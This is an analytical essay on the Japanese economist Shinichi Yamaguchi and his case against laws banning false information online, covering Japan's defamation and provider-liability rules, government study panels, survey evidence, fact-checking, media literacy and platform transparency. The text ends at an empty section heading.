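# Shinichi Yamaguchi on platform regulation and freedom of expression in Japan

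## Yamaguchi's work and Japan's rules on online speech before 2023

Shinichi Yamaguchi, born in 1986, is a Japanese economist who studies online abuse and false information and has advised the Japanese government on both. He works at GLOCOM, the Center for Global Communications of the International University of Japan. He argues publicly that the state should be slow to outlaw false content online, and that it would do better to press platforms for openness, enforce existing laws and promote fact-checking and education. Platforms here are services such as YouTube, X and Instagram, where users publish content for one another. The Japanese policy term for false and misleading information is *gi-gojōhō*. It covers both disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false, and misinformation, which they spread in error.

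Before 2023, Japan had no general ban on false statements and relied mostly on platforms' own efforts to deal with false content online. It had a constitutional guarantee of free expression, criminal and civil laws against attacks on a person's reputation, and a 2001 statute on when internet companies are liable for users' posts.

### Training and research

Yamaguchi holds a doctorate in economics from Keio University and has been an associate professor at GLOCOM since 2020. These details are from the profile in Yamaguchi (2023), *The Future of False and Misleading Information in the Age of "With Fake 2.0"*, a set of slides for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ("the ministry"). The ministry is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and election administration. The researcher database of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists him (entry *Yamaguchi Shinichi*)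 as a lecturer at GLOCOM from 2016 to 2019 and still as an associate professor in 2026. His main field is econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic and social data. The keywords on his research grants range from the games industry and "freemium" pricing to fake news, polarisation and fact-checking.

Yamaguchi is not a constitutional lawyer, and he usually works with surveys. Yamaguchi (2023), *Building a Rich Information Society by 2030*, a set of slides he prepared for another of the ministry's committees, includes a survey of online abuse. He defined nine kinds of abuse and asked people whether they had suffered any of them in the past year. On social media and other internet services 4.7% had, compared with 8.6% offline. Among those aged 15 to 19, the online figure was 9.1%. Yamaguchi concluded that abuse is a problem for society as a whole and that measures aimed only at the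 internet would miss much of it. His categories include death threats and sexual demands, but also telling someone that you will not listen to them any more, which is not an offence. The survey therefore measures how common hurtful behaviour is, but not how much of it is illegal.

He also uses regression to separate influences that occur together. He and his co-author Tanihara studied people who had seen particular false claims, and estimated how the likelihood of spreading a claim varied with a person's judgement of it, literacy, media use and other characteristics. People who believed a false claim about Covid-19 vaccines were 20.7 percentage points more likely to spread it than those who recognised it as false.

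### Government panels and company roles

Most of Yamaguchi's policy arguments reached the ministry through its expert panels. The most relevant here is the information integrity study group, which the ministry set up in 2023 to consider how to keep the flow of information in digital space sound. The ministry's minutes of the group's first meeting (2023), held on 7 November, list a Yamaguchi among the fifteen members present. The minutes give only surnames, but the profile in Yamaguchi's slides to the group that month lists his membership. He also sits on the panel that followed it, which deals with problems of information distribution in digital space, and is one of nine people on the ministry's undated *List of Members* for that panel. The later panel was at work by August 2025, when the Japan Association of New Economy (2025) commented on its *Draft Interim Report* and asked which companies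 the ministry meant to monitor over fake advertisements.

Shinichi Yamaguchi presented to an older body, the Platform Services Study Group, in March 2023, but he does not appear to have been a member. His slides were Yamaguchi (2023), *The Current State of False and Misleading Information and the Measures Now Needed*. The Yamaguchi on the ministry's early *List of Members* for the study group is Itsuko Yamaguchi of the University of Tokyo. Shinichi Yamaguchi's own list of seats from November 2023 does not include the group, although it includes the Cabinet Office's AI Strategy Council, an education ministry committee on teaching online ethics and two health ministry panels on pensions and social insurance. The ministry's *Terms of Reference* for the study group allow the chair to invite outsiders to give their views, so his presentation does not imply membership.

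Panels of this kind can only advise. The experts hear from companies and researchers and write a report, the ministry puts the draft out for public comment, and officials then decide what to take up. Any new statute still needs a bill and a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of Third Summary of Study Group on Platform Services* (2024), for example, the ministry took comments on the draft summary from 14 December 2023 to 17 January 2024 and published the final text in early February. Yamaguchi's seats on these panels have let him present his views regularly, alongside lawyers who often know the statutes better than he does. George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the Platform Services Study Group and the information integrity study group.

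Yamaguchi has also worked with companies, and he lists most of these roles on the profile page of his slides. He sits on the advisory boards of GREE, a games and internet company, and Mercari, which runs a marketplace for second-hand goods, and he advises the firms Siemple and Polimill and the Creator Economy Association. He carried out the abuse survey described above with Google Japan as part of the Innovation Nippon research programme, which he credits where he uses its results. LINE Yahoo, the company behind Japan's main messaging app, convened a panel on democracy that included Yamaguchi and published the panel's conclusions as *Expert Panel on Democracy in the Digital Age: Final Report* (2024).

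### Article 21, unlawful speech and false speech

Article 21 of the Constitution guarantees freedom of speech, the press and all other forms of expression. Its second paragraph forbids censorship and protects the secrecy of communications. Since a 1984 judgment on customs inspections, the Supreme Court has read "censorship" narrowly, roughly as screening by the authorities before publication. A law that made platforms delete posts already published would therefore probably fall outside the absolute ban on censorship, but it would still have to be justifiable under the general guarantee of free expression.

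*Freedom of Expression Transformed by the Internet*, by the Kyoto University law professor Masahiro Sogabe (2023), criticises the theory behind the guarantee of free expression. Sogabe writes that lawyers have pictured free expression as a market in ideas, which assumes that more information is always better, that the state should therefore keep out, and that listeners can sort good information from bad. Social media has produced far more information than anyone can process, and algorithms built to maximise advertising revenue now do the sorting that newspapers and broadcasters used to do. Sogabe concludes that the state has to look after the conditions in which people get their information, for instance by regulating platforms or supporting newspapers, though he calls this a minority view. He would still keep the prohibition on regulating the content of speech on public matters, because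 governments will always be tempted to silence their critics.

The law restricts some true statements as well as false ones. Sogabe points out that *hibō chūshō*, the everyday word for online abuse, is not a legal term. It covers several separate wrongs, including defamation, insult and invasion of privacy. Under the Penal Code, a person commits defamation by publicly alleging facts that damage someone's reputation, whether or not they are true. Truth protects the speaker only if the matter is of public interest and the purpose was to serve the public, so a true statement about a neighbour's past may be unlawful. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen.

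A false statement may also be lawful, which matters more for the dispute over regulation. In September 2022, during floods in Shizuoka Prefecture, a Twitter user posted AI-generated pictures as drone photographs of the disaster. Yamaguchi uses the case in his slides to show how easy such fakes have become to make. The pictures could have misled residents or rescuers, but they damaged nobody's reputation, so nobody could have sued over them for defamation. The claim that 5G radio waves spread the coronavirus did not defame anyone either. Repeating it is not a crime, although vandalising a phone mast because of it is. A false statement becomes unlawful when it also harms something that a statute protects, such as a shop's trade, or a candidate's chances when someone publishes lies to prevent their election. Outside those areas, the government had no legal basis for demanding the removal of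 false content.

### How a platform decided whether to remove a post

The provider liability law of 2001 limited the damages that an internet company could owe over a user's post, and it gave the post's victims a way to find out who had written it. In 2024 the Diet amended the law and renamed it the Information Distribution Platform Act.

For example, a dentist might have complained to a review site that an anonymous post accused her of reusing needles. If the site left the post up, it owed her damages only if removal was technically possible and the site either knew that the post infringed her rights or knew of the post and had good reason to realise that it did. If the site took the post down, the law protected it from a claim by the author if it had adequate grounds to believe that the post infringed the dentist's rights, or if it had passed her request on to the author and received no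 objection within seven days.

If the author objects and says that he has photographs, the site has to decide a factual question that it is badly placed to investigate. The 2001 law did not order the site to delete anything, though the dentist could ask a court to do so. With the flood pictures, there is no complainant to start the process, and any action the platform took would be under its own terms of service.

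### Voluntary action from 2018

The ministry set up the Platform Services Study Group in 2018. *A experiência japonesa no combate à desinformação online* (Farah and Cárgano, 2024), a Brazilian study of Japanese policy up to 2023, describes the group as a response to disinformation. The group's terms of reference suggest a more modest beginning, since they cover trust services for data exchange and how platforms handle users' data, with a catch-all item for anything else. Disinformation did become pressing that year. Farah and Cárgano treat the election for governor of Okinawa as the turning point, because Twitter accounts spread a large volume of false material, most of it against the candidate Denny Tamaki, in a contest about an American military base.

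The group first concluded, in February 2020, that the government should encourage companies to take voluntary measures against disinformation, with regard for freedom of expression (Institute of Geoeconomics, *How democratic states are regulating digital platforms*). According to Farah and Cárgano, the group chose this approach because it doubted that regulation would work and feared a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech for fear of a penalty. One result of the voluntary approach was the Disinformation Countermeasures Forum, whose *Report* (2022) describes its work on fact-checking and media literacy.

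### The death of Hana Kimura and the reforms of 2021 and 2022

Hana Kimura was a professional wrestler who appeared in the reality television series *Terrace House*. Social media users attacked her viciously over her behaviour on the programme, and on 23 May 2020 she died by suicide. Sogabe dates the change in policy from her death and describes the reforms that followed.

One of them made it quicker to identify an anonymous poster. Sender information falls under the secrecy of communications, and a telecommunications company that breaches that secrecy commits a crime, so companies could not readily hand over names. A victim had to show that the post clearly infringed her rights and that she had a legitimate reason for wanting the information, such as a claim for damages. She usually had to go to court twice, because the platform rarely knew the author's name and address. It could supply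 the time of posting and an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), which she then used in a second case against the author's internet provider. Providers kept their records only briefly and had sometimes deleted them by the time she requested them.

The Diet amended the provider liability law in April 2021, and the changes took effect in October 2022. Victims can now obtain both disclosures through a single, simpler court procedure, and the court can order companies to preserve records in the meantime. Many large platforms store the IP address from a user's login but not from each post, and judges had disagreed about whether victims could obtain that login record. The amended law allows them to obtain it when they need it to identify the author.

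The other reform concerned insult, the offence of publicly demeaning someone without alleging any particular fact. Until 2022 the maximum penalty was less than 30 days' detention or a fine of under 10,000 yen, and Sogabe reports that the fine was 9,000 yen or more in most of the few cases that courts dealt with. The Diet raised the maximum to one year's imprisonment or a fine of 300,000 yen, which also extended the time limit for prosecution from one year to three and lifted restrictions on arrest. Sogabe thinks that most people supported the change, but he notes that some critics saw the prison term as excessive and open to abuse against free expression, and some complained that the line between permissible criticism and punishable insult was unclear. He also reports that others wanted a separate offence of cyber-harassment because they thought online abuse resembled stalking more than loss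 of reputation.

Both reforms helped individual victims act against individual authors. They were less useful when thousands of people piled onto one target, especially since many of the posts might be lawful on their own. Neither reform covered content that was merely false. The ministry kept asking platforms to act on false content and mass abuse, though less gently than before. The Platform Services Study Group sent detailed questions to Yahoo, Google, LINE, Meta and Twitter and wanted reasons whenever a company declined to answer, which Sogabe calls a firm line for a body with no statutory backing. Its second report, in August 2022, spoke of supporting voluntary efforts but also called on the companies to assess risks, remove posts faster and explain themselves better. Sogabe considers this effectively a request for self-regulation.

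The group judged the transparency of the companies' answers inadequate and agreed to examine a degree of government involvement. In December 2022 a working group began on the details, and it considered giving victims a statutory right to demand deletion. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (2023) quickly objected. In its *Opinion* on the working group's paper, it accepted that abuse on social media needed urgent attention and blamed the platforms for allowing the situation to develop. But it warned that legal regulation could deter legitimate speech, and it refused to support a statutory right to deletion unless the ministry could clearly remove the danger to free expression and the public's right to know.

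## The case against banning false information, 2021 to 2023

Yamaguchi had urged caution about legal regulation almost two years before the newspaper association did. In April 2021, the month the Diet amended the provider liability law, he presented *The Reality of Abuse and Fake News in Japan and How Society Should Respond* (Yamaguchi, 2021) to the Platform Services Study Group. He reported that 75% of people thought fake news and abuse online needed legal regulation, then explained why he was hesitant.

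### The April 2021 presentation

Part of Yamaguchi's case concerned the people who write abuse. In a 2014 survey of 19,992 people, about 0.5% had taken part in the past year in a "flaming", a wave of critical or abusive posts against one person or company. He estimated that about one person in 70,000 took part in any single flaming. Between 60% and 70% of participants said they had acted from a sense of justice, and he said many do not realise they are writing abuse. Heavier penalties are unlikely to deter people who do not think the penalties apply to them.

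He then turned to South Korea, which had required users of message boards to verify their identity. According to a study that Yamaguchi cited, posts fell from 1,319 to 400 a day, but the share that was abusive did not change significantly. South Korea dropped the requirement in 2012 after the Constitutional Court ruled against it. Yamaguchi concluded that the requirement had silenced ordinary users and done little about abuse. However, if the share stayed the same, the number of abusive posts fell by about 70%, as the total did. A victim might well call that a success, although a large number of lawful posts were lost too.

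Germany required platforms to remove obviously unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for companies that handled complaints badly. Yamaguchi worried that this would lead to overblocking, in which companies delete lawful posts to avoid the risk of a fine. He also thought it dangerous to let a foreign company's staff and software decide what is unlawful. He noted that a French requirement to judge and delete posts within a short time had already been ruled unconstitutional.

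His main objection was that a law that covers very little today might be interpreted more and more broadly until it became a means of suppressing criticism of the government. He therefore asked the group to think about what a law might do in 20 or 30 years. He proposed two tests for new legislation: whether the government had exhausted other measures, and whether the law would affect only its target. Few laws on speech could pass the second test if officials took it literally, since even defamation law makes people hesitate to make true statements.

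Yamaguchi did want some legislation in 2021. He called for laws that "stay close to victims", and he supported the plan to make it easier to identify anonymous posters. He thought easier identification would also deter abuse, and pointed out that about 60% of the comments about Hana Kimura had disappeared after her death. But he asked for balance, because companies or politicians might use easier disclosure to silence critics with lawsuits.

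### From a narrow law to a broad one

By 2023 Yamaguchi had condensed the argument into one slide on the merits and faults of legislation. He used it, with small changes, in his March presentation to the same group and his November presentation to the information integrity study group. He began with public opinion, and in November he said that 74% of people wanted legal regulation of fake news, a figure from a book he had published the year before. The figure does not show what kind of law they wanted, such as prison terms, removal orders or a duty to label doubtful posts.

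He then repeated the slippery slope argument, adding that a law might do some good before officials began to apply it too broadly. He thought this especially likely with abuse and false information, because it is hard to say what counts as either. "PCR tests detect the common cold", one of the claims in his surveys, is false, but "The government hid the true number of infections" might be a lie, an exaggeration or a fair inference from late statistics. The official who decides which may work for that government.

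As evidence, he cited Malaysia and Russia, where he said governments had used laws against false information to target hostile media and politicians. According to his 2021 slides, Malaysia's law carried up to six years in prison, and Najib Razak's government investigated his rival Mahathir Mohamad under it. Parliament voted to repeal the law in 2019, after Najib had lost power. In the same slides, he wrote that Russian authorities could ban news they considered fake and had begun to use a related law against online reports that insulted the state.

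Both governments misused their laws, but neither case follows the course that Yamaguchi describes. Najib's government passed the Malaysian law in April 2018, a month before the election it lost, and used it against an opponent within weeks, without having to stretch it. The Russian punishments that Yamaguchi mentioned in 2021 were for insult, under a separate law. Russia went further in March 2022, but it did this by passing a new law, which made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime with a maximum of 15 years in prison. The two cases support a simpler objection, that a government may want a law against falsehood because it is useful against opponents.

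In his March slides, Yamaguchi also briefly surveyed Asian countries, which he said tended to legislate. Singapore had approved a law that lets the authorities monitor platforms and private chat groups. Under that law, spreading falsehoods through bots or fake accounts can bring up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$1 million. He noted fears for civil liberties there. Vietnam fines people for false posts, and by 2 February 2020 had fined nine over claims about the coronavirus, such as where patients were in isolation. Taiwan's cabinet approved amendments to seven laws in 2019, on subjects such as disasters, food safety and infectious disease. Under the amendments, spreading false disaster information that causes harm could bring up to life in prison. The Philippines and South Korea had bills that had not become law.

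He reported little about how these laws had worked, apart from the Vietnamese fines. The Taiwanese case was worth following up because it was the closest example in his survey to a democracy with narrow laws. He gave no sign that officials there had applied them more broadly than intended.

### What he would allow

Yamaguchi objects to hasty laws but has never opposed all use of the law. In March 2023 he said that legislation has to suit its time and that the government might amend it as technology advances. He also wanted strict action against crimes, partly to deter people who post fakes for amusement. In November he repeated the call for strict action, this time specifying conduct that is already criminal, but he did not repeat the remark about amending the law.

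The November presentation came a year after the release of ChatGPT, and much of it dealt with generative AI. Yamaguchi expected that within a year or two people would no longer be able to tell AI-made text, pictures or video from the real thing by eye. He still advised the group not to start from strong regulation, such as a ban on using generative AI, and asked for the minimum that would limit the damage and bring the greatest benefit to society as a whole. He argued that a strict law would hold back useful applications and innovation without stopping people from using the technology, and that the problems would move to places where they are harder to see. This argument weighs harms against benefits, as an economist would, and does not depend on the slippery slope, but it leaves open what the minimum would contain.

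### The evidence of harm

Yamaguchi has also produced much of the Japanese evidence that false information is a serious problem. He chooses real claims known to be false, asks people whether they have come across them, and asks those who have whether they believe them.

| Presentation | False claims used | Had met at least one | Recognised them as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 10 on Covid-19, 10 on politics | 51.7% | Covid-19 58.9%, politics 18.8% |
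| March 2023 | 12 on Covid-19 vaccines and politics | 40.4% | Vaccines 43.4%, politics 20.3% |
| November 2023 | 6 each on vaccines, politics and conspiracy theories | Vaccines 37.1%, politics 26.4%, conspiracy theories 19.1% | Vaccines 43.4%, politics 13%, conspiracy theories 41.7% |

The 2021 figures come from a September 2020 survey of 5,991 people aged 15 to 69. Yamaguchi deliberately oversampled people who had encountered one of the claims, then weighted the answers to correct for it. The rows of the table do not show a trend, because the claims differ. The figure for recognising vaccine claims is identical in both 2023 presentations, and the November slide cites two reports, so the 18 claims probably come from surveys in different years. The surveys also do not measure how much false content people see in total. The 20 claims of 2020, for example, had spread widely, and fact-checkers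 had already examined them. Someone who fails to recognise a claim as false may also be unsure about it rather than convinced.

Even so, the gap between health and politics is large. Yamaguchi attributes it to the mass media, which corrected claims about the virus and the vaccines far more actively than political claims.

Yamaguchi used two false claims in what he calls an experiment on political support. One was that Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had told the Diet that raising taxes on the rich was a "stupid" policy. The other was that the opposition politician Renhō had opposed a 2004 revision of the child abuse prevention law. Among people who believed each claim (4,297 for Abe and 4,615 for Renhō), he counted those whose support fell. Weak supporters were the most likely to lower their support. Because there are many of them, he concluded that false information could affect election results.

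That goes somewhat further than the study's design supports. Some participants first heard the claim in the survey itself, and the analysis excludes everyone who did not believe it. He describes no comparison group that read something true and equally unflattering. The study shows that people who believe a damaging story think less of the politician, at least when surveyed, but not how long the effect lasts or whether it changes votes.

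These findings must strengthen, to some extent, the case for the kind of law Yamaguchi resists. Preventing harm is the usual reason for restricting speech, and if four in five people cannot spot a false political claim, it is optimistic to expect open debate to correct it. But political claims are also the ones a government is least fit to judge. A law covering the story about Abe would have given his own officials a say in what people could report about him.

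A law on platforms would also have a practical limit, because it would not reach conversations between people. Yamaguchi reported in his February 2023 slides that between 15% and 35% of those who encountered a false claim passed it on, most often in conversation with family, friends or acquaintances. Such a law might still reduce the number of people who have false claims to repeat.

### Whether the argument applies to Japan

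Russia is not a democracy, and in 2018 the same coalition had ruled Malaysia since independence. Japan has independent courts and a strong constitutional guarantee of free expression, so a Japanese government would find it harder to use a law in the same way. Yamaguchi, who looks 20 or 30 years ahead, would presumably answer that a legislature cannot know who will apply its laws by then.

Japan's own record is a better test of whether narrow laws on falsehood tend to expand. The country already has offences of defamation, obstructing a business and lying about election candidates, and Yamaguchi gave no example of officials stretching one of them to silence critics. Each offence is tied to a specific harm, and a court decides whether the prosecution has proved its case.

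Singapore's law is looser on both points. It covers false statements likely to harm public health, security or an election, among other things, and the authorities can order a platform to correct them. In *How to Confront Disinformation*, Eijiro Mizutani (2024), a scholar of constitutional and media law, reports the criticism that the law undermines the rule of law because people have too little chance to challenge orders in court. The slippery slope argument is therefore much stronger against this type of law than against an offence that requires a defined harm and is decided by a judge.

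Court review has limits too. In September 2024 California banned people from knowingly or maliciously distributing deceptive election material, such as a deepfake of a candidate saying words he never said. A federal court soon suspended the law because it probably violated the First Amendment. This could show that review works, or that legislators in an established democracy will overreach even on a narrow subject. Courts also review only the cases that someone brings. When a platform deletes a lawful post to avoid a fine, the person who wrote it will rarely sue, so judges have few chances to correct the overblocking that Yamaguchi feared in Germany.

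The type of legal response also matters. Helm and Nasu (2021), in *Regulatory Responses to 'Fake News' and Freedom of Expression*, distinguish between correcting information, removing or blocking it, and punishing people for it. A mistaken correction leaves the original statement in view, so readers can judge for themselves. Yamaguchi treats all three as one in his slide on legislation.

### The newspapers and the constitutional scholars

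The newspaper association shared his fear of legal regulation, but its comments in early 2023 were about abuse and removal requests. Nobody had proposed a ban on falsehood at that point. The ministry published the association's comments with others in *Opinions Submitted on How Platforms Should Deal with Illegal and Harmful Information* (2023). The association wrote that the line between legitimate criticism and abuse is vague, and that platforms should examine each case and take responsibility for the decision. It said the government should avoid any regulation that involves it in judging what people say. It also defended anonymous speech as a source of useful criticism.

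Google gave the ministry similar advice for its own reasons. It strongly supported self-regulation and warned that legislation would make companies less flexible. The resemblance is relevant because Yamaguchi has done research with Google Japan. But his findings are unflattering to platforms, and the newspapers reached much the same view while blaming platforms for the problem. The Japan Association of Music Enterprises disagreed, arguing that platforms could never keep up with the volume of posts and that victims of persistent offenders needed a legal right to demand action directly from the company.

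Several constitutional scholars want the state to do more than Yamaguchi proposes, but by means other than a ban. Kento Yamamoto's *A Sketch Map of State Intervention in the Information Space* (2026) sets out their positions. Masahiro Sogabe argues from the public's right to know that the state has a duty to secure the supply of information citizens need in a democracy when the market provides too little of it. He cites in support a 2017 Supreme Court judgment on the licence fee of the public broadcaster NHK. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto believes that platforms have replaced the competition of ideas with a competition of stimuli because they earn money from users' attention. He says that one could even call it the state's constitutional duty to restore fair competition.

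Kento Yamamoto himself questions whether the state must always keep out. If free speech is valuable because it helps people find the truth or govern themselves, then non-intervention is only a means to that end, and whether it works depends on the medium, the condition of the press and how far people can trust the state. He suggests borrowing from broadcasting law, which requires a balance of news, education, culture and entertainment. Platforms would have to offer a balanced feed by default, and users could switch to one that maximises attention. He thinks this may call for less suspicion than an ordinary restriction on content, because it would affect the order of posts without prohibiting any. He recognises that a government could define the categories to bury unwelcome views, and he would have platforms write and publish their own standards under outside supervision.

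Yamaguchi's argument about stretched definitions also applies to those categories, but it is weaker against a rule that bans nothing. Mizutani's view is closer to Yamaguchi's than the others' are. He considers some state involvement indispensable, including legislation if necessary, because voluntary measures may have no effect without it. But he would minimize new content rules and interference in individual moderation decisions, because governments might abuse them, and would focus on making platforms explain what they do.

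## What Yamaguchi proposes instead of bans

Making platforms explain what they do is also the first thing Yamaguchi asks for. In his 2023 presentations, he said the government should play a supporting role by encouraging the industry's own efforts, continuing to talk to the companies and pressing them for transparency. Platforms, fact-checkers, teachers and researchers would do most of the work. He told the ministry that false information existed long before the internet and has no cure, but that society can reduce the harm it does.

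### Transparency for Japan

Yamaguchi conceded in March 2023 that ordinary users care little about what platforms disclose. In a survey with Google Japan, he had asked people which information about platforms they would like to see. For almost every item, only 30% to 40% said yes, fewer than he had expected, according to the ministry's minutes of the 42nd meeting of the Platform Services Study Group (2023).

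He concluded that transparency is useful only if somebody uses the results to decide policy. If one platform publishes evidence that a measure works, the others can adopt it and officials can ask why they have not. To judge a warning that appears before people share an article they have not opened, for example, an analyst needs to know how many people saw it and how many then decided not to share, rather than the total number of posts the company deleted that year. The minutes of the information integrity study group's second meeting record that Yamaguchi asked in November for a precise definition of the data that platforms need to publish.

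He also wanted "local transparency", meaning figures and explanations specific to Japan. Most large platforms are foreign, and a company can report deleting millions of posts worldwide without revealing how many were in Japanese or whether anyone who reads Japanese checked them. For the same reason, he wanted platforms to have staff and procedures to deal with users in Japanese.

Yamaguchi asked platforms to give researchers more data than the totals they publish, and complained that X had done the opposite. At the same meeting, Shibuya, another member of the group, presented a study that used such data. Shibuya had collected Facebook posts about Covid-19 from January 2020 to May 2021 and found 75 influential pages. Two of them mainly spread claims that fact-checkers had judged false, yet they drew more reactions than mainstream media pages did. Many smaller accounts around them posted similar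 material, so deleting one account would probably achieve little. Shibuya said that X had since stopped giving academics the access needed for large studies of this kind, and that TikTok offered research access only in Europe and the United States.

### Platform tools and advertising income

Some of the tools Yamaguchi recommended already exist. Some services label doubtful posts or warn users who are about to share something they have not read. Others use AI to detect likely insults and ask the author whether they really want to post them. These tools leave the decision to users but can make them pause before sharing a post or attacking someone. Yamaguchi wanted companies to find out which tools work and adopt those widely. He also suggested that platforms prioritize fact-checks where a false claim is circulating, so that people who see the claim are likely to see the correction too.

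His list of existing measures includes compulsory phone registration for people who post comments. This is a little surprising, given his 2021 criticism of South Korea's identity checks. But the Korean checks were required by law, while a user who dislikes one company's registration rule can use another service. He also supported wider use of any of these measures only if there is evidence that it works.

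A warning will not deter someone who publishes falsehoods for a living. Yamaguchi explains their business through the attention economy, in which publishers and platforms make money by capturing attention, whatever the quality of the information. People now read single articles they find through social media or search engines and rarely read a whole newspaper, so a publisher can make more money in the short term from a sensational headline than from a reputation for accuracy. During the 2016 American election, students in Macedonia produced large numbers of false stories, and some sites earned more than $2,000 a day. In Japan, the creator of a fake news site that spread xenophobic falsehoods told reporters he did it for the money.

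Yamaguchi wants platforms to stop advertising money from reaching sites that carry false information, including sites in Japanese. Google, Meta and TikTok signed a similar commitment in the European Union's 2022 code of practice on disinformation. Yamaguchi told the ministry that platforms had drawn strong criticism in Europe for not doing enough to stop this funding.

One difficulty is that advertisers buy online space in bulk across many sites without examining each page, according to *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech* (Toriumi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement that Yamaguchi co-wrote. Some advertisers keep lists of sites to avoid, but these are insufficient, according to the statement. Somebody also has to decide which sites belong on the list. That is easy for a site that invents everything, but harder for a local news site with one inaccurate story about vaccines,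 which could close if it lost its advertising. Yamaguchi's worry about vague definitions applies here too, although a company rather than a government would decide.

In August 2024, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, told the ministry not to treat false information and digital advertising as one issue. It said officials had not defined digital advertising clearly or studied the market enough. The association was right to ask for a narrower target, though the Macedonian sites show why the two subjects are hard to separate completely. But cutting off advertising money would not stop people who spread falsehoods for political reasons, the other main motive Yamaguchi names.

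### Fact-checking and the Suga vaccination

On 16 March 2021, the media reported that Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga had been vaccinated against Covid-19, and a claim that the injection was fake spread on Twitter. Yamaguchi counted the tweets about it and found that 95% affirmed the claim on the day of the report. After a fact-checking organisation published an article, 99.79% of tweets were spreading the fact-check. Yamaguchi mentioned similar results from other cases in his March slides, and he told the meeting that fact-checking was extremely effective.

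The count shows a complete change in what people were posting, but not that anybody changed their mind. Suppose there were 1,000 tweets before the article, of which 950 affirmed the claim, and 1,000 afterwards, of which all but two spread the correction. The people who posted the 950 might all have gone on believing the claim and stopped tweeting about it, while other people shared the article. One person can also post many tweets, and most people who read a claim never post about it, so Yamaguchi went further than a count of tweets allows when he said in the meeting that 95% of *people* were posting in the belief that the claim was true. Some believers might also have lost interest without the fact-check, and there was no comparable rumour without one to test this.

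He is more careful on the slide itself, where he writes that fact-checking can change who is talking and acknowledges the backfire effect, in which a correction makes some believers more convinced. He expects fact-checking to mainly benefit people with moderate views who search for information online, because they are now more likely to find something accurate. The tweet count fits that argument fairly well.

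Japan had little capacity for fact-checking. In March 2023, none of the 102 members of the International Fact-Checking Network was Japanese, and Yamaguchi blamed a shortage of staff and money. He pointed to South Korea, where a university acts as intermediary, foundations and platforms pay, and news organisations do the checking. Funding in Japan was not very dependable. LINE Yahoo gave the Japan Fact-check Center, which opened in October 2022, ¥20 million in the 2022 financial year but only ¥5 million in the next. The experts Yamaguchi interviewed gave high priority to checking claims about disasters, elections and health.

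A fact-checker that depends on a few donors may come to share their politics. Yamaguchi proposes an independent panel of experts that would review each organisation's output every year and publish its findings on how the organisation works and whether it is biased. Readers could consider the findings, and platforms could use them to choose partners. Bias would be hard to judge from verdicts alone. If a fact-checker had ruled against one party twice as often as against another, it might be biased, or the first party's supporters might have spread twice as many falsehoods. The panel would also have to look at the claims the organisation had chosen not to check. Yamaguchi did not say who would appoint the experts or pay them.

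### Literacy and detection

Yamaguchi thinks media literacy is as necessary as Japanese or mathematics. His evidence is a study with Tanihara that used logistic regression to relate a person's likelihood of spreading a claim to their belief in it, their media literacy and other characteristics. People with the lowest media literacy were 27.1 percentage points more likely to spread a vaccine falsehood than those with the highest. The gap for belief was 20.7 points. Since the model accounts for belief, the literacy gap cannot arise only because literate people are better at spotting falsehoods. They may also be more reluctant to pass on something they are unsure about.

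The 27.1-point difference is between people at opposite ends of the literacy scale, and a school course would be unlikely to move anyone that far. The regression also compares different people at one time, and those with high literacy may be more cautious for reasons unrelated to anything a course can teach. Yamaguchi recognised part of the problem and called for repeated tests to find out how long the benefits of teaching last, and for research into which kinds of literacy matter. He also noted that the task would be large, since Japan has about 20,000 primary schools and 10,000 junior high schools.

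Yamaguchi found that people in their fifties and sixties were worse than the young at recognising false claims, especially political ones, so schools would miss the people who most need help. When a member of the information integrity study group asked how to reach them, he suggested local authority courses, leaflets for people buying a smartphone, and television. He advised against slogans such as "I won't be fooled", which an anti-fraud campaign had used, because research suggested that people who say this become easier to fool. He had also worked on a campaign of short videos with influencers. People played the videos more than 7.6 million times, although the number of plays does not measure what they learned.

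Even a well-taught viewer may not recognise a good deepfake, and Yamaguchi wanted detection tools that anyone could use. A user would upload a suspicious picture and learn, for example, that there was an 80% chance that AI had made it. He mentioned a University of Tokyo system that reportedly caught nine out of ten fake videos. That figure doesn't show how often the system mistakes real videos for fakes. If it wrongly flagged one in ten real videos, and 50 of 1,000 videos of an earthquake were fake, it would catch 45 fakes and flag 95 real videos. Detection tools still make mistakes in 2026, partly because a tool that works on the output of existing generators can fail on the output of a new generator.

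Yamaguchi warned of such errors in November 2023, citing a reported example from the Israel-Hamas war. He therefore also supported Originator Profile, a technology that attaches verified information about the publisher to a web page. It helps readers tell a real newspaper from an imitation, but it doesn't help them judge whether the newspaper's story is true.

### A forum of equals

Yamaguchi called cooperation essential, and in November he proposed a forum in which media companies, platforms, trade associations, educators and academics would meet as equals. They would exchange technology and good practice, warn each other about new kinds of false content and work out joint measures. Japan had already tried something similar with the Disinformation Countermeasures Forum. Yamaguchi thought discussion between equals had been difficult there because most members were academics and other experts.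 He was open to a second version of it or a new body.

Equality would also be hard to achieve because the platforms hold most of the data. A teacher or newspaper editor cannot easily challenge a company's account of its own service without independent figures, so the forum would depend on the transparency that Yamaguchi also wants.

The LINE Yahoo expert panel's final report of March 2024 shows what a smaller group of this kind could agree on. The constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto chaired the seven-member panel, which also included a magazine publisher, a former head of the Tokyo police and Yamaguchi. Many of the panel's recommendations resemble Yamaguchi's, such as continued support for fact-checking, labels on AI-made content and regular transparency reports. The panel also wanted the industry to agree on standards for hiding or deleting harmful content and for reducing payments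 to publishers of such content, and it wanted platforms to reward good journalism using measures other than page views.

The panel went somewhat further on regulation than Yamaguchi had in his own presentations. It recorded a view among its members that some discussion of regulating platforms was necessary, because individuals cannot protect themselves from services that exploit their mental biases. It also argued that limits on the attention economy could be compatible with democracy. But it warned that regulation might hold back innovation, and it preferred that government and companies work together. The joint text does not attribute the view to anyone, so it is not evidence that Yamaguchi had changed his mind.

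The panel illustrated the limits of moderation with a platform that checks up to 100 million items a day. It calculated that even with 99% accuracy, about 10,000 harmful items would remain. This assumes that about one item in a hundred is harmful. The panel did not mention that, on the same assumption, the platform would also wrongly remove about 990,000 harmless items a day.

### Whether voluntary measures are enough

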